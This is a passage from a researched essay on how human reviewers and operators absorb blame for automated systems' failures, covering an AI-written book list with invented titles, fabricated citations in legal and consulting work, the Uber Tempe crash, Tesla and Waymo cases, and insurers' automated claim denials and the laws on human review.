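The deadline is just as unclear. Buscaglia freelanced late at night, after a day job editing and proofreading for AT&T. At two hours a night, the checking would have taken him nearly 13 evenings. An editor at King Features could have done it all in a little over three working days. About three months passed between February, when Buscaglia put the package together, and its publication in May. That was enough time for the checking, so if Buscaglia had too little time, the reason was his workload, his pay or a much earlier deadline.

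Koebler's internship also gives a flattering picture of how such material used to be made. Bayne, in *journalism dreams*, calls it silly to pretend that syndicated material of this kind was ever more than "lowest-common-denominator filler". The fairest comparison is with the inserts King Features sold before chatbots existed. But readers in Chicago had a better alternative. Bell's apology, which Belshaw quotes in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, contrasts the insert with the carefully reported summer coverage that the paper's own staff had published for years.

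### A careless centaur

On a less sympathetic reading, Buscaglia was a centaur who used his tool badly. King Features says it prohibited AI, and there is no sign that anyone there told him to use it. He said he normally checked the chatbot's output but didn't this time. Doctorow allows for such people, comparing the centaur to a cyclist who may ride recklessly and crash but who at least makes their own choices.

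The errors were also easy to catch. Doctorow's argument about attention concerns rare mistakes in output that is mostly right, whereas two-thirds of this list was wrong. Anyone who picked three of the 15 titles at random and looked them up had about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one fake. Buscaglia or an editor at King Features or either newspaper could have done that in a few minutes. Apparently nobody tried, so the list is weak evidence of how well people check a machine's work.

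The case also fits the premise about labour costs only loosely, because the companies saved money by outsourcing and the freelancer used AI on his own initiative. But a firm can benefit from AI that it officially forbids. "They know that I can't write 48 stories or whatever it's going to be," Buscaglia said of the people who want so much content. If King Features knew this, it lost nothing by banning AI. It could order more than one person could write, receive the copy on time, and dismiss the writer if readers found out how he had produced it. The remark is vague, though, and Buscaglia made it after he had been caught.

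Dan Sinker, a Chicago writer whom Belshaw quotes at length, has the simpler explanation that nobody cared, including the writer, the editors, and the people who sold and bought the supplement. Indifference explains the missing checks even if nobody planned to have a scapegoat. Doctorow's statement that Buscaglia "was being paid to take the blame" suggests such a plan, but there is no evidence of one. There is much better support for the weaker claim that Buscaglia ended up with the blame because he was the easiest person to drop.

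King Features' records could probably settle most of this. The most useful would be the assignment, with the number of articles, the fee and the deadline, and any messages in which an editor asked how one man was producing so much. Older inserts would also help. If a single writer made a comparable one for similar pay before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and its books were real, then the job was possible without AI and Buscaglia's carelessness explains most of the failure. If King Features used to divide the work among several writers, or stopped paying a fact-checker once AI made the copy cheap, Doctorow is largely right, whether or not anyone mentioned a chatbot.

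### Deloitte's refund

Buscaglia's case alone doesn't show that blame usually falls on individuals. A few months later, a similar mistake cost a large firm money. The Australian government had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist. One was a book attributed to a real law professor at his university, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

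In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government had hired the firm, so it sought repayment from the firm. Deloitte may have disciplined the employees who wrote the report, but their names did not lead the news coverage as Buscaglia's did. The newspapers had likewise contracted with King Features, and whether it refunded any of their money would be a fair test of how much of the loss it managed to pass on.

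Deloitte's refund counts against the idea that a firm can always shift the blame to a worker. It doesn't refute Doctorow's wider complaint, because a firm that keeps most of its fee may still profit from careless work.

### Lawyers and invented citations

The rule that lawyers are personally responsible for their court filings was settled long before chatbots. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. In 2023 a New York judge applied this rule to two lawyers whose brief against the airline Avianca cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He fined the lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

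Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions from around the world that deal with such inventions, and it passed 1,000 entries in the first half of 2026. Many entries concern people who represented themselves, and some judges only issued a warning, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers.

Personal responsibility is easier to defend for lawyers than in Buscaglia's case. Lawyers usually decide which tools to use, can look up a citation in minutes, and can refuse to sign until they have. A junior lawyer with too many briefs and an impatient partner has less freedom, but the rule makes no exception for a heavy workload. Being blamed for a machine's mistakes therefore doesn't make someone a reverse centaur. The blame becomes unfair when the person had no reasonable chance to prevent the mistake.

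Even in law, the individual isn't always penalized. In May 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over false citations in a brief against the insurer State Farm, but did not penalize the individual lawyers. A lawyer at one firm had used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at the other, who put its false citations into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked them.

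Two months later, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow and removed them from a prison case. She did not penalise the firm, which she found had made reasonable efforts to prevent AI misuse. The firm's rules required lawyers to get approval before using AI for legal research. King Features similarly cited its own ban, but it never had to show a judge what it had done to enforce it.

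## The safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez was supervising one of Uber's self-driving test cars in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Vasquez had about four seconds at most to correct the car's mistake, whereas a lawyer can spend an hour on a doubtful citation before signing. Vasquez had been looking down until about a second before the crash, and she is the only person prosecutors charged over the death.

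### What the software detected

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added laser sensors, radar, cameras and its own driving software. It was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet away and 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her.

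| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
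| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Every time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the positions it had recorded for her, so it had no record of an object moving steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, whom they met routinely.

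### The brakes

By the time the software predicted a collision, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. The company had capped automatic braking at about three-quarters of the car's maximum on that road. It had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no sound or light signaled its start.

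By the end of that second, the car could no longer prevent the crash with the braking it was permitted to use, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched them off whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result,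 but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result when it drove an ordinary XC90 towards a dummy with a bicycle. After the crash, Uber moved its radar to another frequency and left Volvo's system on.

### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet to make note-taking simpler, and the driver took on both jobs. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars. Other companies, including Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

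This is close to Doctorow's premise about labour costs. The second person might have spotted Herzberg, although watching the road wasn't their main job, and few people would watch television at work beside a colleague who could report them.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and for 34% of that time she was looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records contradict this. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the show and was reading work messages on a second phone, as Lauren Smiley reported in *Wired* in 2022.

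Uber banned phones and had a camera pointed at every operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule and dismissed nine. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe alone. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage, and she received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

An attentive driver might have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg in plain view under the streetlights. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. Drivers typically need about 1.5 seconds to brake for something unexpected, which would have left about 0.4 seconds to spare. Braking later would still have made the impact less severe.

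### Who paid for the crash

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes. After these it listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which methamphetamine may have affected, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. This order is not a ranking of guilt, because the NTSB's job is to prevent accidents and it expressly does not assign blame.

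The operator faced much harsher legal consequences than the company. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor said she had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, a charge that carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea deal, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

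Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and the company closed its Tempe operation and laid off the staff there, including Vasquez. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora. But no manager faced prosecution for removing the second operator or for leaving the camera footage unwatched.

Vasquez only partly fits the term "moral crumple zone", which is often applied to her and which Elish coined for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. She deserved some of the blame, because the television show was her choice and, unlike an Amazon driver with a bad route, she could overrule the machine at any moment. The stronger criticism of Uber is that it had removed or disabled several other protections, including Volvo's automatic braking and the second operator, and then relied on a person to keep watching a machine that usually needed no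 help.

### Why people stop watching

The NTSB summed up the research on monitoring automation by saying "humans are very poor at this task". Psychologists have been studying the problem since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more signals as a watch went on. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist in Cambridge, built a blank clock face with a single hand that moved one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to press a key. In results he published in 1948, people missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and 28% by the end of two hours. Swapping the watcher every half-hour prevented the decline, whereas Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of continuous driving.

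Mackworth's experiment explains less about Vasquez than it seems to, because his volunteers were trying to see the jumps, while she put her phone in place before she left the garage. She had also been on public roads for only 39 minutes when the car hit Herzberg.

Research on automation complacency fits her case better. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 40 people work on a flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines and dealt with most of the faults. They noticed only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between good and bad every ten minutes. People who only had to monitor the engines did very well in both conditions. So complacency may arise largely because people with several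 things to do take their attention away from whatever seems to be working on its own. A phone gives a bored supervisor something else to do, and Uber's tablet occasionally did the same.

Uber's cars were reliable enough that an operator could become complacent. Before the crash, they had driven the 11-mile loop of Vasquez's last trip about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles, without killing anyone. Vasquez herself had completed it 73 times. *The New York Times* reported soon after the crash that the company's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the operator, but many interventions have nothing to do with danger. On Vasquez's last trip, for example, the software warned her that it was about to disengage, she took the wheel, and ten seconds after logging the event she switched it on again. She had learned to expect a warning when she needed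 to take over.

Rare targets are also harder to find, even for someone who is looking. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Some of these misses were hasty key presses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely vanished in a simple search if people could take back their last answer, but it persisted in later experiments with more realistic luggage.

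Studies of ordinary drivers suggest that Vasquez's behaviour was an extreme form of a common pattern. In 2021, Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT reported on where Tesla owners looked just before and after switching off Autopilot, which steers and keeps distance under the driver's supervision. With Autopilot on, 22% of their glances down or at the centre screen lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% when they drove themselves. In a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, drivers who had used Volvo's similar system for a month were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they were at the start. The study included only ten of these drivers, but their change over time is what the theory of complacency predicts.

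Employers can take steps to keep operators attentive. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time behind the wheel to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. But drivers can learn to work around such alerts. In 2024 the same insurance institute reported that Tesla drivers had learned how quickly they had to respond to the car's reminders to keep them from escalating, and did other things between reminders.

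### A better machine and a worse supervisor

A more reliable car can be safer even if its supervisor pays less attention. Suppose a car makes 1,000 errors over some distance, each of which would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. The supervisor looks away 5% of the time and catches every error that occurs while they are watching, so they prevent 950 crashes and 50 happen. An improved car makes only 100 errors over the same distance, but the supervisor now looks away 30% of the time, so they prevent 70 crashes and 30 happen. Crashes fall because errors drop by a factor of ten while inattention rises only sixfold.

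Complacency still caused 25 crashes, because a supervisor who stayed as alert as before would have let only five errors through. But it would cancel the whole gain from the better software only if the supervisor looked away half the time. A car that makes fewer than 50 errors is safer than the original even if the supervisor is asleep.

The example assumes that errors are no more likely when the supervisor is looking away, which may be too generous. Vasquez's longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg on its next lap. If people relax on roads that seem easy, and the software sometimes fails there too, more errors will get through than you would expect from the averages. The distance driven may also change. A company that doubles its fleet because the cars have improved will have 60 crashes instead of 50, though some of the extra miles may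 replace trips by human drivers who would have crashed more often.

The improved car puts fewer supervisors in Vasquez's position, 30 instead of 50. But when it makes an error, the supervisor is six times as likely to be looking away, and footage from the camera in the car will prove it. The company could truthfully say that its software had prevented 20 crashes, while 30 people took the blame for a lapse that the company could have predicted when it designed the job. So the worker may shield the firm from blame, just as Doctorow says, even though the public gets a safer service instead of a worse one.

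This also makes it harder to excuse the firm. A company that knows its supervisors look away 30% of the time can estimate how many errors they will miss, even if it can't predict which supervisor will be looking away at the wrong moment. It can treat that rate as a property of its system, like the range of a sensor, and decide whether the system is safe enough.

### When a jury divides the blame

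Tesla defended a Florida lawsuit by arguing that the driver alone was at fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

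In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending.

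The verdict is therefore not final, and the punitive damages seem more likely to be overturned than the rest. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that they have no legal basis when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. If the appeals court removed only the punitive damages, Tesla would still owe the $43 million.

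McGee's case shows that a company can lose when it blames an inattentive human supervisor, even one the jury considers twice as culpable as the company. It doesn't show how the law treats an employee, because McGee was a customer. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, told CBT News that the verdict reflected shared responsibility but stressed that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do. A similar argument would have helped Vasquez less, because her three weeks of training covered the limits of Uber's system.

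The two cases also differ because one was civil and the other criminal. A civil jury can divide fault by percentages and make each party pay its share. A criminal court must decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, and prosecutors find it easier to build a case against the person in the driver's seat. California prosecutors also charged a driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, whose Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. The premise about blame therefore holds up better for criminal punishment than for civil damages.

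Most cases never reach a verdict, so it is hard to know how often companies would have to pay. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer in the Florida case, according to *Tesla challenges $243 million verdict in Autopilot death trial*, but it has settled others. In September 2026 it settled a suit over the death of a driver whose Model S hit a parked fire engine with Autopilot on, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The terms are confidential.

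### Cars with nobody in the seat

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with no human driver, and the size of the business is evidence that companies don't need a person to absorb the blame. Waymo (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026 and more than 400,000 rides a week. Its own researchers found in 2025 that across 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads.

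When a driverless car does cause harm, the company is the obvious one to blame. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California suspended its permit, the chief executive resigned, and the company later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Lawmakers are also making companies more responsible. Since July 2026 the police in California have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

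These services still employ people to help the cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on replies from seven companies in early 2026, explains that a car contacts a remote worker when it can't proceed or isn't sure how to. The worker usually answers a question or suggests a route, and the software decides whether to follow the advice. This avoids much of the vigilance problem, because the car requests help instead of relying on someone to notice a problem. It doesn't help with errors that the software fails to recognise, like the ones in Tempe.

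Waymo had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars, whereas Doctorow said Cruise had 1.5 workers per car. The figures aren't quite comparable, since several people share each post over a week. But even with five people to a post, Waymo would need only one worker for every eight or nine cars. Human oversight can require few workers if the cars seldom need help, though none of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their cars needed it.

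The companies differ in what they let remote workers do. Tesla lets them take over and drive at up to 10 mph. Waymo says its staff do not drive the cars. In rare cases some of its American employees could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph, but they have done so only in training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Half of Waymo's remote workers are abroad and need only a local driving licence, and the senator's office objects that they may not know American traffic rules. Interiano (2026) told the senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which now runs driverless lorries, has its specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks and restricts personal devices at their desks.

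No federal standard covers this work, and liability for a remote worker's mistake has barely been tested. One Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. If the car had hit a child getting off the bus, Waymo could have blamed the worker, and the child's family could have blamed Waymo because its software accepted the answer.

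Some companies already keep the records needed to identify an individual worker. Aurora logs each session under the specialist's user ID, although it says it investigates errors to improve its tools and procedures. An employer would normally have to pay for an employee's careless advice in a civil suit, but that doesn't protect the employee from dismissal or prosecution. The risk to workers is probably greatest at Tesla, because a remote worker who is steering a car when it hits someone looks much more like its driver than one who has only answered a question.

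## Doctors who sign insurance refusals, and laws that require human review

Doctors who refuse claims for American health insurers run less risk than people who steer robotaxis remotely. One doctor can sign refusals that leave thousands of patients with bills, but patients who go to court usually sue the company rather than the doctor. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have made human review one of their main protections against automated decisions, though how well it protects people depends on what the reviewer does before signing.

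### How Cigna refused claims in batches

In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") at Cigna, an insurer that covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. Software compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna will accept for each diagnosis and flags those that don't match. The flagged claims go to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, because many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

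Former employees said that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. According to Cigna's internal documents, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Spending five minutes on each of that doctor's claims would have required about 30 doctors working full time over the same period.

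Cigna's refusals closely match Doctorow's reasoning about cost and haste, because they made financial sense only if nobody spent much time on them. An ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost the company a few hundred dollars, so it had found it cheaper to pay for many inexpensive tests. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would produce 17,800 extra refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a proper review had cost even $200, reviewing them all would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the estimated saving.

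Before PxDx, Cigna had paid for every nerve test without review, so the software replaced automatic payment with automatic refusal. It did not replace careful review by doctors. Most of the saving came from unpaid claims, but Cigna also saved on wages. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. The system also turned a job that calls for medical judgment into one that calls for almost none. This is job deskilling in Braverman's sense, whether or not any of the doctors lost their medical skills.

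Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna refuses a claim, and that the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". PxDx does seem to be a simple matching program, and Cigna adopted it more than a decade before the story appeared. But the claim that it doesn't use an algorithm is hard to defend, and the software's sophistication makes little difference to the doctor who signs.

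Some refusals were surely right, and Muney argues that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded tests. The speed of the reviews proves that doctors did not meaningfully examine the claims, but not whether most of the refusals were wrong. Neither Cigna nor its critics have published a count of how many of the 300,000 refusals a careful doctor would have reversed.

### Nobody to hold responsible

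Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

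This is close to an accountability sink in Davies's sense, where nobody gets the blame. A doctor signed van Terheyden's letter, but other people had written the list. Patients can still challenge a refusal, and the outside reviewer overturned this one, but few people get that far. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, and van Terheyden had the advantage of being a doctor.

Doctorow's version of the argument, in which the worker absorbs the blame, doesn't fit the Cigna case well. ProPublica named three of the doctors, but the lawsuits that followed are against Cigna's companies. The doctors could be held legally responsible, though such cases have been rare. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court let the state medical board investigate an insurer's medical director for refusing to approve a gallbladder operation, because the court considered the refusal a medical decision.

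One likely reason is that a wrong refusal saves the insurer money. Uber and King Features were embarrassed by public failures, but an insurer that wrongly refuses a $350 claim usually hears nothing more about it, so it does not need a scapegoat. It needs the doctor's signature to satisfy the rules on medical review. The premise that the worker takes the blame therefore seems to depend on who the error harms and how visible the harm is.

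### The lawsuits over PxDx and nH Predict

In a California class action, Cigna argued that it had kept its promise to have a medical director decide what was medically necessary, because the patients themselves said that doctors were using the software. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

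The ruling was only a partial defeat for Cigna. Drozd was deciding whether the case could continue, so he took the patients' account of the system as true. He dismissed all their claims for the benefits themselves because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six, including the woman the case is named after, could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna had produced evidence, which they did not rebut, that it hadn't used the system on their insurance claims. Cigna (2025) denies that any of its decisions broke federal benefits law.

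Two patients now lead the case. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), both sides proposed that the patients ask for class-action status by 29 October. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case, *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (Law360, 2023), is under way in Connecticut and shares witnesses and documents with this one.

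UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, based on what happened to similar patients. In November 2023, families of patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal programme for older Americans, sued UnitedHealth. They allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors to cut off payment.

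UnitedHealth denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but can't refuse it. Difficult cases go to about 122 physicians, who the company says judge each patient individually and don't rely on nH Predict. Coordinators do use the tool to help choose when to review a patient's stay, so it can affect when the question of ending payment comes up, even if no physician looks at its estimate.

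The coordinators may also have had little freedom to depart from the estimate. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If that is accurate, the coordinators were much more fully reverse centaurs than Cigna's doctors, because their work was judged against the machine's prediction.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) should bring out more evidence. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators, why it developed the tool, and how its internal AI Review Board supervised the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. The magistrate judge also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay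 more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests a link, but UnitedHealth introduced the contractor and the tool together, so the increase doesn't show which of them caused it.

The surviving claims allege that UnitedHealth broke its written promise that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make the decisions. No court has ruled on whether it did. On 1 September 2026, the judge let the company amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The amendment, which the plaintiffs opposed in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), adds a defence based on the rule that courts should not second-guess rates filed with a regulator.

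Potter (2026) noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that a widely shared claim of a "90% error rate" for nH Predict had resurfaced that month. The plaintiffs actually allege that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed, according to Zachary (2026) in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*. Their complaint puts the share of policyholders who appeal at about 0.2%, and those people probably have unusually strong cases. A random sample gives a better idea of the error rate. In 2022 the health department's inspector general published a review of 250 requests for advance approval that large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in one week of 2019, and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is about one refusal in eight, far below 90%, but the review covered many insurers and kinds of care.

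### What the laws ask of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, bars insurers from letting software refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other health professional competent in the specific clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The requirement of a competent physician predates SB 1120, and the patients suing Cigna rely on the earlier version. SB 1120 adds rules for the software, which must not base its findings solely on data about groups of patients and must be open to state inspection. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would probably not escape it by denying that its system is AI.

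A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds without opening a file is breaking this law. But states generally can't regulate the health plans that large employers fund themselves, which cover more than half of Americans insured through work, and Medicare Advantage falls under federal rules. Those rules require insurers to consider the individual patient. In 2024, the Medicare agency told insurers that an algorithm's prediction of the length of stay can't by itself justify ending payment.

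Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their own view, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene.

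The word "solely" could let companies evade the rule, because one click by an employee might seem to take a decision outside it. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidance, which requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

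The Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the bank could have said a human had decided, SCHUFA could have said it had decided nothing, and the applicant would have had nobody to challenge. This is the problem Davies describes. If nH Predict operated in Europe, a court would have to ask how strongly UnitedHealth's staff draw on its estimates, whoever signs the refusal.

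The EU's AI Act describes the reviewer in more detail. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people for credit, jobs and public benefits. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, or undue deference to the machine. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border forces can be exempt.

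Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system performs, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not fine the individual reviewer, so it places responsibility on the organisation, as critics of crumple zones want.

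None of this is enforceable yet. The rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention private insurers' decisions on claims.

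| | SB 1120 | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2025 | May 2018 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Competence | Clinician competent in the specific issue | In guidance only | Required, with training |
| Authority to overrule | Only the clinician may refuse | In guidance only | Required |
| Minimum time per case | None | None | None |
| Automation bias | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Reviewers must be able to stay aware of it |

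If Doctorow is right about haste, the most serious omission in these laws is a minimum time for review. SB 1120 implies that a doctor needs long enough to read the record, and "support" in Article 26 could include enough colleagues to share the work, but a regulator would have to argue for those readings. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work comes closer to addressing this by requiring delivery and taxi apps to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. It also protects those people from dismissal or discipline for overriding a decision. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

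### Green's objection to human oversight

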